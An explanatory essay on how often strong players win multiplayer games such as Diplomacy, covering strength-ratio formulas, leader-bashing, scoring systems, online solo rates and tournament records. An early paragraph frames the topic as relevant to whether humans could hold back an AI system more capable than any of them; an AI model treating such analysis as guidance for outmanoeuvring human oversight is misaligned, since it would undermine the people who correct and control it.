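# How often the strongest players win multiplayer strategy games, and whether opponents combine against the leader

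## How to read a win rate when more than two people play

A free-for-all is a game in which three or more players compete individually. Examples include Risk, a dice-driven wargame of world conquest; Catan, in which players trade resources to build settlements; and Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and war set in Europe before 1914. Unlike chess players, players in these games choose whom to oppose, so a strong player may have to beat several rivals working together. Allan Calhamer, who designed Diplomacy in 1954, drew partly on the card game Hearts, in which he had noticed that players gained by joining forces against the leader.

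The records of these games partly show how far such combinations hold strong players back. This is of some interest beyond the hobby, because an AI system more capable than any single human would still face a great many humans, who might hold it back as players at a table hold back a leader. But the records are easy to misread, because a win rate means little unless you know how many people were playing.

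### From a win rate to a strength ratio

Whether a win rate is good depends on the baseline rate, the share of games an average player would win if every game had one winner. At a table of N players this is 1/N, which is 50% for two players, 25% for four and about 14% for seven. Someone who wins 35% of her games at a table of seven is therefore a very good player, because she wins about two and a half times as often as an average player would. If she won 35% of her chess games and lost the rest, she would be weak among her opponents, because an average player would win half.

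Multiples of the baseline do not compare well across tables, however. Twice the baseline is a perfect record in a two-player game and only 29% at a table of seven. A better yardstick is the strength ratio, w. Give every ordinary opponent a strength of 1 and the player in question a strength of w, and suppose that her chance of winning equals her share of all the strength at the table:

p = w / (w + N − 1), or, turned round, w = p(N − 1) / (1 − p).

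A player who wins 40% of games at a table of four has w = 0.4 × 3 / 0.6 = 2. The same player would win 67% of games against a single opponent. A player who wins 35% at a table of seven has w = 0.35 × 6 / 0.65, or about 3.2, which corresponds to winning 76% of two-player games. The chess player who wins 35% of her games has a w of only 0.54.

| Strength ratio w | Two players | Three players | Four players | Seven players |
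|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 14% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 3.2 | 76% | 62% | 52% | 35% |
| 6 | 86% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 54 | 98% | 96% | 95% | 90% |

As the last column shows, to win even half of her games at a table of seven, a player must be good enough to beat a typical opponent six times out of seven. To win nine games in ten, she must be good enough to beat him 98% of the time. These figures assume that nobody gangs up on her. A modest win rate in a large free-for-all is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the other players combined against the winner.

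For two players, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, 2026). The Plackett–Luce model extends it to more players. This extension rests on an axiom that R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, under which the relative chances of any two competitors stay the same whoever else is present. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) shows how to get from many competitors back to two by applying Luce's axiom to a set with two members. That step justifies converting a 35% win rate at a table of seven to 76% in two-player games.

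Hammond and Johnson (2015), in *Multi-Opponent James Functions*, reach the same result by a method that is easier to picture. Each player tosses their own coin, which lands heads half the time for an ordinary player and two times in three for the strong player. If exactly one player gets heads, that player wins. Otherwise, everyone tosses again. At a table of four, the strong player is the only one with heads in 2 of every 24 rounds on average, and each of her three opponents is in 1 of every 24. She therefore wins two of every five rounds that produce a winner, or 40%, as in the worked example.

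Diplomacy players have built rating systems on this principle. Diplomacy World's *How exactly does it work?* describes the Ghost-Rating, in which a player rated 120 should win twice as often as a player rated 60 at the same table. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Judge Diplomacy Player Ratings* explains an older system for games played by e-mail, which converts ratings into strengths and divides the expected points in proportion to them. In its worked example, seven players have ratings from 800 to 1500, where 1000 is average. The best player has 20.09 of a total strength of 65.92, and is therefore expected to get 30% of the points. The method also works when opponents are unequal, because one can add up their actual strengths instead of writing N − 1.

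### Why a combination breaks the formula

The key assumption is that opponents act independently. Hammond and Johnson say their formula suits contests with minimal interaction among competitors, such as bowling, sprinting or swimming. They exclude horse racing and short-track skating, where competitors can get in each other's way. Luce's axiom has drawn similar criticism. Fang and colleagues note that critics often find it too restrictive, but that people still use it because it keeps the mathematics tractable.

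Suppose Anna beats Ben in 76% of their two-player games, so her chance of winning is about 3.2 times his. Under Luce's axiom, that ratio should stay the same when Carla joins them in a free-for-all. But if Carla and Ben agree to attack Anna first, the ratio will not hold, and Ben may well become the favourite. The formula assumes that the opponents hinder one another exactly as much as they hinder the strong player, but opponents who combine stop hindering one another for a while.

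A strength ratio computed from results at a table therefore reflects everything that affected those results, including skill, the dice and the other players' behaviour. If a player with a true two-player win rate of 76% wins only 20% of games against six opponents because they gang up on her, her w at the table comes out at 1.5, as if she won only 60% of two-player games. A game that depends heavily on luck could produce the same figure without any ganging up. The ratio can also be too high, since a persuasive player may recruit opponents to her side and win more often than her two-player skill would suggest.

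The game designer Lewis Pulsipher gave the best-known account of what the other players do. Meeple Mountain's *Tabletop Analog Game Design*, a review of the 2011 collection that contains his chapter "The Three-Player Problem", identifies him as the designer of Britannia and many Diplomacy variants. According to the summary of the chapter in Skeleton Code Machine's *Solving the three-player problem*, the two players who are behind in a three-player game of conflict will generally team up and attack the leader. Pulsipher calls this leader-bashing, "simply the tendency to attack whoever is ahead", and it can occur at a table of any size. The attackers need no explicit agreement, because each can look at the board and pick the same target.

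According to Pulsipher, one of three things then happens. The game may go on indefinitely, because the other players bring down each new leader as they did the last. The leader and an attacker may exhaust each other, so that a player who stayed out of the fight wins. Or a player who can no longer win may attack one of the two who still can, which gives the other the win. This third outcome is kingmaking, which Pulsipher calls the "petty diplomacy problem", a term borrowed from R. Wayne Schmittberger. These are a designer's observations, not counts of games, so they describe how combining against a leader can work but don't show how often it happens.

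Pulsipher's earlier blog post, *Design Flaws to Watch out for in Multiplayer Games* (2007), adds two conditions for leader-bashing. It must be clear who is leading, and enough of the other players must be able to reach the leader. When some players cannot reach the leader, there is less leader-bashing, and those players distract the ones who could have attacked the leader.

Players who expect an attack have two common responses. One is to hide their strength, which Pulsipher calls sandbagging. A sandbagger aims to sit in second or third place, let the others bring down the leader, and then move past them all. The other is turtling, or purely defensive play, in which a player builds up forces behind a secure border while the rest wear each other out. Both make a record harder to interpret, because the player in front halfway through a game need not be the strongest at the table, and a strong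 player may have good reasons not to be in front yet. So evidence that people attack the *leader* is not quite evidence that they attack the *best player*, although they may do that too at a table where everyone knows everyone's reputation.

Kingmaking has a less predictable effect on win rates. The Thoughtful Gamer's *Losing Propositions Kingmaking As A Design Challenge* objects to it because the leading players no longer control the result. A kingmaker has nothing left to gain within the game and may decide by an outside grudge or friendship, according to a gaming wiki quoted in Skeleton Code Machine's *Is kingmaking a problem to be solved?* If such choices are arbitrary, they add luck and pull everyone's win rate towards the baseline. But they may not be arbitrary. Cole Wehrle, the designer of the wargame Root, defends kingmaking as the subject of his game, and in a game of that kind,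 playing well includes being the rival whom a player with no chance of winning prefers.

### The rules of Diplomacy

All of this matters most in Diplomacy, because the game has no dice and players talk a great deal. According to the rulebook from its current publisher, Renegade Game Studios (2023), the only element of chance is the random allocation of countries at the start. Seven players each take one of the great powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 provinces that are supply centres, and each centre supports one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and the other powers with three each, which leaves twelve unclaimed. Once the powers have taken those, they can grow only by capturing centres from each other.

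Before each turn the players negotiate, privately if they like, and their promises are not binding. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so a player learns of an ally's betrayal only after it has happened. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province. A unit cannot dislodge another on its own; it needs the support of more units than the defender has. Players therefore need to cooperate almost from the first move, and two weak neighbours can stop a stronger one by coordinating their orders.

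A player who holds 18 of the 34 centres at the end of an autumn turn wins outright. Renegade Game Studios' quick-start rules call this a solo victory, which players shorten to "a solo". Eighteen is a majority, so the winner then has more units than all the other players combined. A leader with 17 centres still faces an equal number of enemy units if the other players manage to work together.

The leader's opponents can often prevent a solo win without equal numbers. An attack that is only as strong as the defence fails, so certain sets of positions are impossible to break as long as the defenders order correctly. Players call such a set a stalemate line. If the opponents hold one that keeps enough centres out of the leader's reach, the leader cannot win a solo, however well they play. The survivors can then agree to a draw, which they all share equally under the rules.

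Draws make the 14% baseline too high for solos. If half of all games ended without a winner, the average player would solo in only 7% of games, and someone who soloed in 14% would be winning at twice the average rate. If we exclude the draws, this player won 29% of the remaining games, which gives a w of 2.4. But that assumes draws affect all players equally, and a strong player may be the reason a game was drawn.

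Face-to-face games often end because time runs out. Under the rulebook, the player with the most centres then wins, but the quick-start rules list a time limit as one of the ways a game can end in a draw. Finishing with the most centres is called topping the board, and it is much easier than winning a solo because 10 centres may be enough. A record that counts board tops as wins is therefore not comparable with one that counts only solos.

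Players also distinguish games by how much "press", or messaging, they allow. In full-press games players negotiate freely, while in no-press games, also known as gunboat, they send no messages and must infer each other's intentions from the moves. Steinke, in *EIDRaS Explained*, regards full-press games as the more accurate demonstration of skill, and the rating system he describes gave a no-press game half the weight of one with private messages. That weighting was a judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it.

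### Scoring a game that nobody wins

The value of a draw depends on the scoring system, and so does a player's willingness to risk a draw for a solo. The simplest method is draw-size scoring. According to the blog series *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a solo takes all the points under this method, the players in a draw split them equally regardless of centre count, and everyone else gets zero. Under sum-of-squares scoring, a solo still takes all the points, but in a draw each player's share is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts.

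If a game ends with four survivors on 10, 10, 8 and 6 centres, draw-size scoring gives each of them 0.25. Sum-of-squares scoring divides the square of each player's count (100, 100, 64 and 36) by the total of 300, which gives them 0.33, 0.33, 0.21 and 0.12. Organisers have also used blends of the two. The Diplomatic Pouch's *Diplomacy Tournament Scoring System* gives a formula in which each player's value is the square of the centre count plus four times the count plus 16. Each survivor receives their percentage of the total for all seven players, including those eliminated.

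| Result | Draw-size | Sum-of-squares | Tournament formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 1 | 1 | 75 |
| 10 centres in the draw | 0.25 | 0.33 | 28.5 |
| 8 centres in the draw | 0.25 | 0.21 | 20.4 |
| 6 centres in the draw | 0.25 | 0.12 | 13.9 |

These differences change what players fight over. Under draw-size scoring, the three larger powers can raise their shares from 0.25 to 0.33 by eliminating the player with six centres before they agree to the draw. Players call this whittling, and Arkenstone Publishing's *Overview of the Diplomacy scoring conundrum* accepts its logic because it considers a draw among fewer players a stronger result. The same elimination is worth less under sum-of-squares. If the three victors took two centres each, the leaders would go from 0.33 to 0.37. But a leader who took just one centre from the player with eight would rise from 0.33 to almost 0.40 under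 sum-of-squares, and would gain nothing under draw-size scoring.

Players complain about both systems. The instalment on centre-based scoring in *Tournament Scoring* (2020) praises sum-of-squares for producing definite results but concedes that it exaggerates small gaps. In *Moderate scoring systems*, a thread on the webDiplomacy forum, one participant found that players with one or two centres had almost no reason to fight for survival, while the stronger ones squabbled over centres of no strategic value. JECE (2022) replied by objecting instead to draw-size scoring, also called winner-takes-all, because players had so much to lose that they set up a stalemate line when they could have gone for the win.

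But simple arithmetic suggests that sum-of-squares scoring gives the leader, at least, less reason to try for a solo than draw-size scoring does. Suppose that a player on 10 centres can either accept the four-way draw or try for a solo, and that a failed attempt ends in defeat. The attempt is worth making under draw-size scoring if it succeeds more than one time in four, but under sum-of-squares it must succeed more than one time in three. For the player on six centres the threshold falls from 25% to 12%, but a solo from six centres is very unlikely. That player can still help to stop someone else's solo, and the reward for doing so is 0.25 of a game under draw-size scoring and 0.12 under sum-of-squares, compared with nothing if the solo succeeds.

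## How often online Diplomacy games end in an outright win

About 20% to 70% of Diplomacy games end in an outright win, or solo, depending on who is playing, whether they can talk to each other and what the scoring gives to the losers. The average player solos in a seventh of those games, or about 3% to 10% of all games played. Because draws push this rate below the 14% baseline, an individual record is hard to judge without knowing how many games end in a solo.

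### Two figures from one website

webDiplomacy is a website where people play Diplomacy online. In October 2021 one of its members posted the results of 37,831 ranked games on the standard map in a forum thread called *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*. The member had scraped them, meaning copied them automatically from the site's database, about a year earlier. Russia soloed in 10.9% of the games, Turkey in 10.8%, and Italy, the least successful power, in 5.3%. Only one power can solo in any game, so the seven rates can simply be added up, and they come to 59%. That is 8.4% per seat.

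A site moderator replied that the 59% figure was very different from their own experience. The poster accepted the point and suggested that games from before the site had a draw button might have skewed the figure. Another member had found about 60% in a similar analysis in 2015, but added that most games on the site are not between experienced, or even dedicated, players.

The poster then narrowed the data to games that were more likely to involve experienced players. On webDiplomacy each player stakes points on a game, and the stakes form a pot. The poster kept only games under draw-size scoring with a pot of at least 707 points, which is 101 from each of the seven players. That left 295 games, and the solo rates for the seven powers added up to 24.4%, or 72 solos. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 30%. The rate per seat was 3.5%, with an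 interval from 2.8% to 4.2%. Even the top of that range is about half the rate for all ranked games.

A confidence interval doesn't account for errors in the data, and the poster suspected there were some. They could not remember which of their spreadsheets contained which errors, or exactly how they had selected the games, except that they were from the "last 3 years or something like that". They also warned against making much of the differences between powers in the smaller sample, where Germany had the most solos (14) and Italy the fewest (6).

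The low figure is unlikely to be a spreadsheet error, because another count from the same site also found few solos. In December 2020 a member called teccles searched webDiplomacy and reported the results in the thread *How often do games draw?* Among full-press games with draw-size scoring and bets of at least 101 points, teccles found 57 solos and 224 draws, a solo rate of 20.3%. Many of these games are probably also in the scrape, so this count is better treated as a check on the original arithmetic than as a second sample.

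The 59% is harder to reconcile with a larger dataset that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) compiled with the site's help to train a program. In *No Press Diplomacy*, they report that 39.9% of the 156,468 human games ended in a win and 60.1% in a draw. (In the same table, the seven powers' win rates add up to only 37.7%, which the paper doesn't explain.) They mention no restriction to ranked games, and 16,633 of the games used other maps. The powers' draw rates imply that the average draw included about 4.5 players, compared with 3.5 in the scrape. A draw among four or five survivors often means that people stopped playing early, so casual games that ended by agreement may account for much of the gap, though this is a guess.

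### Other sites and older games

Before websites took over, people played Diplomacy by e-mail through programs called judges, which collected orders and worked out the results. Josh Burton analysed 10,953 of these games in *The Statistician*, a series for The Diplomatic Pouch, and found that 52.1% ended in solos. According to the webDiplomacy thread *Soloing as Italy*, his data came from the same judge ratings as the worked example with seven unequal players above, and most of the original games have since disappeared.

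Solos were more common when players could not talk. They ended 58.8% of the 4,878 no-press games and 46.7% of the 5,492 full-press games. The 583 games with restricted messaging had the same rate as full press. The gap was wider in the Diplomacy Skill Index, which Conrad Minshall compiled in the mid-1990s. Its eighth edition lists 413 standard games with a solo rate of 42.4% and 135 no-press games with a rate of 69.6%. Self used an earlier edition of the same underlying records in *Lies, Damn Lies and Diplomacy* and found that almost exactly half of 635 judge games had ended in solos by September 1995.

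Without messages, players who want to block a leader have to guess one another's orders. That would explain why no-press games end in solos more often, and it fits the idea that talking helps the leader's opponents more than the leader. But people choose which kind of game to join, and those who like no-press games may take more risks.

A small sample comes from PlayDip, another website, where all rated games use draw-size scoring. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring*, nopunin10did (2019) used 179 full-press games to test whether solos were more common when more powers had been eliminated, and found no evidence that they were. The post doesn't give the solo rate, but it can be worked out from the null deviance in the statistical output. The null deviance measures how badly a model fits if it gives every game the same chance of a solo, and it depends only on the number of games and solos.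 It implies 90 solos in the 178 games that the regression used, or 50.6% (95% interval 43% to 58%).

| Games | Number | Solo rate | Solo rate per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| webDiplomacy scrape, all ranked games | 37,831 | 59.1% | 8.4% |
| webDiplomacy scrape, high stakes, draw-size scoring | 295 | 24.4% | 3.5% |
| Paquette and colleagues | 156,468 | 39.9% | 5.7% |
| Burton, full press | 5,492 | 46.7% | 6.7% |
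| Burton, no press | 4,878 | 58.8% | 8.4% |
| Diplomacy Skill Index, standard games | 413 | 42.4% | 6.1% |
| Diplomacy Skill Index, no press | 135 | 69.6% | 9.9% |
| PlayDip, full press | 178 | 50.6% | 7.2% |

The newest of these counts dates from 2021, and there seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026. Most of them fall between 40% and 60%, but the figure for high-stakes games on webDiplomacy is lower. A player who solos in 14% of games wins at less than twice the average rate in the full scrape, but at four times the average rate in the high-stakes games.

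Not every draw means that the other players stopped a leader. Burton expected drawn games to last longer than solos, because many draws follow a failed attempt at a solo and the player attempting it may refuse to give up for years of game time. But the two kinds of game took about equally long. He concluded that players agree to some draws well before they have to, and perhaps give up on their own chances too soon.

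### Do stronger players produce fewer solos?

Many experienced players would expect the fall from 59% to 24%. President Eden, a member of webDiplomacy, argued in *How often do games draw?* that experienced players all know how to form a stalemate line and can see a solo coming well in advance, so winning is almost impossible unless somebody throws the game. On this view, most solos happen because beginners fail to notice the danger.

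But the two figures differ in scoring as well as in stakes. The high-stakes sample contains only games with draw-size scoring, while the full scrape appears to include many games from a system that webDiplomacy has since abandoned, called points per supply centre. Under that system, players received a share of the pot for each centre they held, even if someone else won. The searches by teccles separate the two differences, at least for games with press:

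| Scoring, full-press games | All stakes | Bets of at least 101 points |
|---|---|---|
| Points per supply centre | 63.5% of 27,084 | 60.6% of 406 |
| Draw-size | 42.2% of 12,725 | 20.3% of 281 |

Solos were half as common in high-stakes games as in other games under draw-size scoring, but almost as common under per-centre scoring, where the three-percentage-point difference could easily be chance. The high-stakes games excluded most beginners, so if beginners' blunders were the main source of solos, the solo rate should have been lower under both systems.

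The no-press games follow the same pattern. Under draw-size scoring, the solo rate was 44% overall and 32% at high stakes. Under per-centre scoring, it was 69% overall and 75% at high stakes, though teccles warned that the last group had only 67 games. Experienced players evidently know how to stop a leader, but stronger fields seem to produce fewer solos only when the scoring gives players a good reason to prevent them.

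This assumes that bet size is a fair measure of experience. teccles called it an easy way to set some kind of quality bar but was unsure how useful it was. People who bet more may also care more about the result, and a beginner who plays carefully might defend better than an experienced player who has lost interest.

One member in the thread suspected that high-level games end in draws because of "fear or grandstanding", not because good players can always force draws. *Winning Diplomacy*, a strategy guide, similarly complains that online rankings reward drawing. It also says that players everywhere repeat the belief that solos require others to make mistakes, and calls that belief unfalsifiable and discouraging to newcomers. The belief is hard to refute, because after any solo someone can find an order that would have prevented it. But if experienced defenders rarely made such mistakes,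 almost no high-stakes games would end in solos, and a fifth to a quarter of them did.

### How much the scoring explains

Per-centre scoring weakens the incentive to stop a leader. Suppose a player with 10 centres can either help block a rival or keep her own centres and let the rival win. Under per-centre scoring she gets 10/34 of the pot, or 29%, in both cases. Under draw-size scoring she gets nothing if the rival wins and 25% if she helps force a four-way draw. President Eden recalled that a player with 14 or 15 centres could easily win a per-centre game if somebody else had 10 or more, because the second-place player had so little reason to fight for the draw.

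*How often do games draw?* (RoganJosh, 2021) quotes an article in which Calhamer, the game's designer, warned that making draws less valuable might give players less incentive to unite against the leader. He also thought that equal shares of a draw encouraged the smallest power to keep fighting, and that the leader might win if that power collapsed.

Sum-of-squares scoring is a partial test of this. It gives the leader less reason to gamble on a solo than draw-size scoring does, but it also gives small powers less reason to prevent one. On webDiplomacy, 50.1% of no-press games with sum-of-squares scoring ended in solos, according to a member called jasnah, compared with teccles's figure of 44% under draw-size scoring. The small powers' weaker resistance seems to have mattered more than the leader's caution. Another member guessed that players with one to three centres, who would get almost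 nothing from a draw, were handing someone the win out of spite.

Judging by teccles's counts, scoring accounts for between 40% and 65% of the fall from 59% to 24%. Of all the full-press games teccles counted, 56.7% ended in solos, close to the figure from the scrape. The rate was 36 points lower, at 20.3%, in high-stakes games with draw-size scoring. Restricting the games to draw-size scoring first lowers the rate by 14 points, to 42.2%, and then restricting them to high stakes lowers it by another 22. In the opposite order, stakes account for 13 points and scoring for 24. Neither order is more correct, because each restriction has a larger effect when the other is already in place.

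The 21-point gap probably overstates the effect of scoring, because the two systems were used partly in different periods. When teccles split the full-press games with per-centre scoring into two halves by date, the solo rate fell from around 70% in the earlier half to 50% in the later one. Something other than scoring had made solos rarer, perhaps better knowledge of stalemate lines or a change in who was playing. If most of the draw-size games came from the later period, the fair comparison for ordinary players would be 50% against 42%, and the effect of scoring would be about 8 points.

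The best-known figures for no-press games have the same weakness. In *Is the Diplomacy Map Unbalanced?*, RoganJosh gave solo rates of about 70% under per-centre scoring and 40% under draw-size scoring. They come from a collection of about 15,000 games that he had announced earlier in *Gunboat Stats* (RoganJosh, 2020). Another member noticed that all the per-centre games in the collection dated from before 2017. RoganJosh had also left out every game that ended by 1905, but this probably didn't matter much, since teccles's searches produced similar rates.

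The change over time can't easily explain the whole gap between the two scoring systems, though. At high stakes the gap was 40 points, twice the decline within per-centre scoring. A more serious problem is that players could choose their system. Those who enjoyed stopping solos may have preferred draw-size scoring, and might have stopped more of them under any rules.

Draw-size scoring doesn't guarantee a low solo rate either, as the PlayDip sample shows. Sites that divide the points from a draw in the same way can still give players different reasons to accept one. VillageIdiot, who learned to play on PlayDip, explained in *How often do games draw?* that its ratings rewarded solos heavily and penalised players for drawing below their statistical potential. Players therefore took risks to reduce a four-way draw to a three-way one, and a skilled opponent could exploit the disorder to win.

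### Abandoned positions

Solos may also be common online because players quit. When a player stops sending orders, their units stand still and the neighbours easily take their centres. If one neighbour gets most of them, that neighbour may reach 18 centres without outplaying any active opponent. The high-stakes games might have fewer solos simply because players with more points at risk are less likely to quit.

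Missed orders, at least, do not seem to be the main reason so many games end in solos. A member in *How often do games draw?* recalled that in about 2015 around 60% of webDiplomacy games ended in solos even after he had removed those with missed orders, though he couldn't check the figure. Burton excluded games under rules that leave an absent player's units standing, and an earlier instalment of *The Statistician* says that he usually excluded abandoned games too. His solo rate for full-press games was still 46.7%, slightly higher than the 42.2% for draw-size games on webDiplomacy, where people did leave.

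Excluding unfinished games can't have distorted Burton's figure much. According to *Solo Percentages*, about 7% of full-press judge games were never finished. His solo rate of 46.7% would fall to about 43% if all of those games had ended in draws, and rise to about 50% if all had ended in solos.

Quitting may still have affected the games he kept, because on the judges somebody else could take over an abandoned position, and a replacement who takes over a ruined position can't do much to stop a leader. The Diplomacy Skill Index hints at how common replacements were. It awards seven points for a solo, seven divided by the number of survivors for a draw, and nothing to anyone who drops out. In standard games the average power earned 1.22 points and the average person 0.82, and Minshall attributed the difference to dropouts.

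Players can also give up without missing an order. In *How often do games draw?*, swordsman3003, who writes the Diplomacy blog BrotherBored, called players giving up mid-match the worst problem of online Diplomacy. He argued that a player with three centres under sum-of-squares scoring has every reason to stop trying and start another game, and can do so without harming the reliability rating that webDiplomacy displays. A filter for missed orders would not catch this. jasnah, who almost always played private games, replied that they couldn't remember the last match that a quitter had ruined, so the problem may occur mainly in games among strangers.

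Under draw-size scoring, 42.2% of ordinary games end in solos, compared with 20.3% of high-stakes games. A rough calculation shows how common giving up would have to be to explain the whole difference. Suppose that ordinary games in which everyone keeps trying end in solos as rarely as high-stakes games do. Then 27% of ordinary games would need to have a quitter if every game with a quitter ended in a solo, or 44% if only 70% of them did. These shares are not absurd for public games on the internet, but nobody in these discussions had measured the true one. Abandonment in the broad sense could therefore explain anywhere from very little to all of the 22-point difference. Missed orders alone probably explain only a few points.

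Quitting also can't be separated neatly from scoring. If swordsman3003 is right, a scoring system that gives small powers almost no points causes some of the quitting, and therefore the solos that follow from it.

### What would settle it

To separate these explanations, researchers would need each game's date, scoring system and result, the ratings of all seven players at the start, and a record of any missed orders or replacements. Much of this may already exist. Paquette and colleagues say that researchers can request their dataset from webDiplomacy if they describe their purpose and sign a confidentiality agreement. The games are anonymised, so researchers testing the effect of experience would also need the site to supply a measure of each player's strength.

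When webDiplomacy withdrew per-centre scoring, it created a natural experiment. An analyst could take people who played regularly both before and after the change and compare their games in the months on either side. The players would be largely the same and the long-term decline would have little effect over so short a period, so a sudden drop in solos would be good evidence that the scoring change was responsible. To measure abandonment, the analyst could compare games with and without missed orders under the same scoring system, and look for less obvious forms of giving up, such as a small power that stops defending its centres against the leader.

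Players in ordinary games are probably more unequal than those in high-stakes games, as well as weaker on average. A veteran playing six beginners may solo more often than one playing six other veterans. Both a weaker field and a more uneven one would raise the solo rate, and we can't separate the two effects using these counts. The 24% figure comes from games where most players were probably of similar strength, so it is little evidence of how well six opponents can hold back a much stronger player.

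## What the strongest Diplomacy players achieve

Individual records are better evidence of how much one strong player can outperform six opponents. In face-to-face tournaments, the players with the best records over many games finish first in about 35% to 42% of them, compared with 14% for an average player. Most of these first places are probably not solo wins, because tournament games usually stop before anyone reaches 18 centres.

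### What the tournament records count

The World Diplomacy Database holds the results of 11,381 boards of standard Diplomacy, 9,974 from tournaments and the rest from leagues. Its table of players has columns headed "Victories" and "Topping" but defines neither. Judging by the figures, "Victories" counts every first place, shared or not, and "Topping" divides a shared first place equally among the players who tied. Anders Schroder Amundsen has six victories from ten boards and a topping rate of 52.5%, or 5.25 boards. The only way to get 5.25 from six first places is to take five alone and share the sixth with three other players. Darryl Winder has eight victories from 17 boards and a topping rate equivalent to 7.5 boards, which fits seven sole first places and one shared with another player.

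"Victories" appears to count every first place, and "Topping" appears to divide the shared ones. Since nobody can share a solo, neither column is a count of solos. Topping is the better measure here because the shares on each board add up to one, so the average is exactly one in seven. The two rates can differ widely. Peter Hawkins, for example, has a victory rate of 60.9% but a topping rate of 38.4%. Some scoring systems in the World Diplomacy Database rank players by draws alone, so a shared first place may sometimes mean only that the player was part of a draw.

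Three players near the top of the table, Samy Malki, Xavier Blanchot and Gwen Maggi, have each played at least 100 boards. The table below converts their topping rates to strength ratios and adds two players with shorter records. The confidence intervals are approximate because they treat shared first places as fractions of a win.

| Player | Boards | Victories | Topping | 95% interval for topping | Strength ratio w | Equivalent in two-player games |
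|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maggi | 334 | 41.3% | 35.5% | 31–41% | 3.3 | 77% |
| Blanchot | 108 | 47.2% | 39.5% | 31–49% | 3.9 | 80% |
| Malki | 101 | 47.5% | 42.1% | 33–52% | 4.4 | 81% |
| Denis Serrano | 45 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 35–63% | 5.6 | 85% |
| Amundsen | 10 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 25–78% | 6.6 | 87% |

Amundsen leads the table, but his ten boards are compatible with a strength ratio anywhere from 2 to 21. Players with short records dominate the top of any such ranking because their luck has had less time to even out. Of the top 25 players, 13 have 28 boards or fewer. An average player has a 0.8% chance of topping at least five boards out of ten, so among a thousand average players with ten boards each, about eight would do so, and all eight would rank near the top.

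Maggi topped the equivalent of 119 of 334 boards, which luck can't explain, since an average player would expect to top about 48, give or take 13. Some short records reflect skill too. Tanya Gill topped 43.5% of only 31 boards, but she also won the North American championship in 2022 and later the European one, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *MINT Student Tanya Gill Wins European Diplomacy Championships*.

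The table ranks players by topping rate, so it also shows that no one with at least 100 boards has a higher rate than Malki's 42.1%. That is below the 50% that a strength ratio of 6 would give. Malki's rate probably overstates the player's strength a little, because the best of several long records is likely to include some good luck.

These strength ratios compare players with other people who attend conventions, many of whom attend rarely. Of the 1,544 people whom the World Diplomacy Database records at World Championships, 1,141 (74%) entered only once. A one-time visitor may still be an experienced player, but regulars probably have an advantage. Most of the records are also old. The database's *Variants' statistics* lists 684 boards from 2005 but only 44 from 2024, and 77% of all boards in the database date from before 2010.

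### Time limits and early draws

Time limits end most face-to-face games before their natural end, according to Arkenstone Publishing, and practically all modern tournament systems then count centres to decide who did better. RoganJosh, who collected the no-press statistics, argued in *All Diplomacy Scoring Stinks*, a 2020 forum thread, that there is no such thing as playing for a solo under a time limit. In *How often do games draw?* he added that time limits, and whether a game belongs to a tournament or a continuing ranking, affect play much more than the scoring system does.

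A participant in the same thread listed when nine boards ended at Carnage, a games convention, in 2019:

| Carnage 2019 | Last game year of each board |
|---|---|
| First round | 1904, 1907, 1906 |
| Second round | 1906, 1907, 1906 |
| Third round | 1903, 1905, 1904 |

The game begins in 1901, and a power that starts with three centres needs fifteen more for a solo win. To get them by the end of 1903, it would have to gain five a year, which is hardly possible unless its neighbours collapse. Even a solo win by the end of 1907 would require gaining more than two a year without a setback.

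The games were short partly because of the clock and partly because players could vote to end them early. A single vote against kept a game going. The participant cast the only vote against a draw in 1904, despite sharing the lead, because they had flown nine hours to attend and wanted to play for more than two. That game lasted until 1907. Another player blocked a draw in about 1904 because he needed a higher score to win the tournament, and his game ended a year later. The votes were anonymous, so nobody had to agree to a draw for fear of annoying the others. The participant suggested that players at a convention may prefer sitting in the bar with their friends to playing on.

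Games lasted longer when Carnage moved online in 2020. Of the 18 boards that the participant listed, 17 reached at least 1906 and two reached 1910. In 2019, only five of the nine boards reached 1906. The absence of a bar might explain the difference, but the events could also have had different time limits and players.

Elimination counts also suggest that tournament games end early. The World Diplomacy Database shows 164 eliminations on 100 boards in 2019, so an average of 5.4 of the seven players survived. In the 413 standard e-mail games in the Diplomacy Skill Index, about 3.2 players per game lost all their centres, twice as many as on the tournament boards. But these counts don't give a solo rate, because a leader can reach 18 centres while several rivals survive. There is no well-known solo rate for the World Championships, although somebody could compile one from the database's list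 of their boards.

Early endings could raise or lower the best players' topping rates. A player who leads in 1904 benefits if the game stops before the others can combine, and can finish first with far fewer than 18 centres. But a short game also gives a skilled player less time to recover from a bad start or a hostile neighbour, which would pull everyone's results towards 14%. We can't tell which effect is larger without comparing the same players in timed and untimed games. The 35% to 42% range is therefore a good measure of how often these players finish first, but not of leader-bashing.

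### World Championships

The *International prize list of Diplomacy* names the champions of 33 World Diplomacy Championships from 1988 to 2025, and 26 different people won them. Cyrille Sevin and Andrew Goff have won three each, and Doug Moore, Maggi and Nicolas Sahuguet have won two each. No one has won two in a row, and Goff came closest, winning in 2009 and 2011.

Champions have failed to win the next World Championship 32 times in a row, so if their chance of winning it is constant, it is probably no higher than about 9%. Some of these failures may have occurred because the champion didn't enter, since the event moves between continents. Even a much stronger player would struggle to retain the title, because a World Championship has had 87.5 entrants on average, which gives an ordinary entrant about a 1.1% chance of winning.

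By that standard, some regulars have done very well. According to the World Diplomacy Database, eleven people have entered at least 12 World Championships, and together they have won ten titles from 155 entries, or 6.5%. Goff won three times in 13 entries, while an average entrant would expect 0.15 titles from that many. Sevin won three times in at most 11 entries. Edi Birsan has entered 23 times and never won. The database covers only 31 of the 33 events, so these rates could change slightly.

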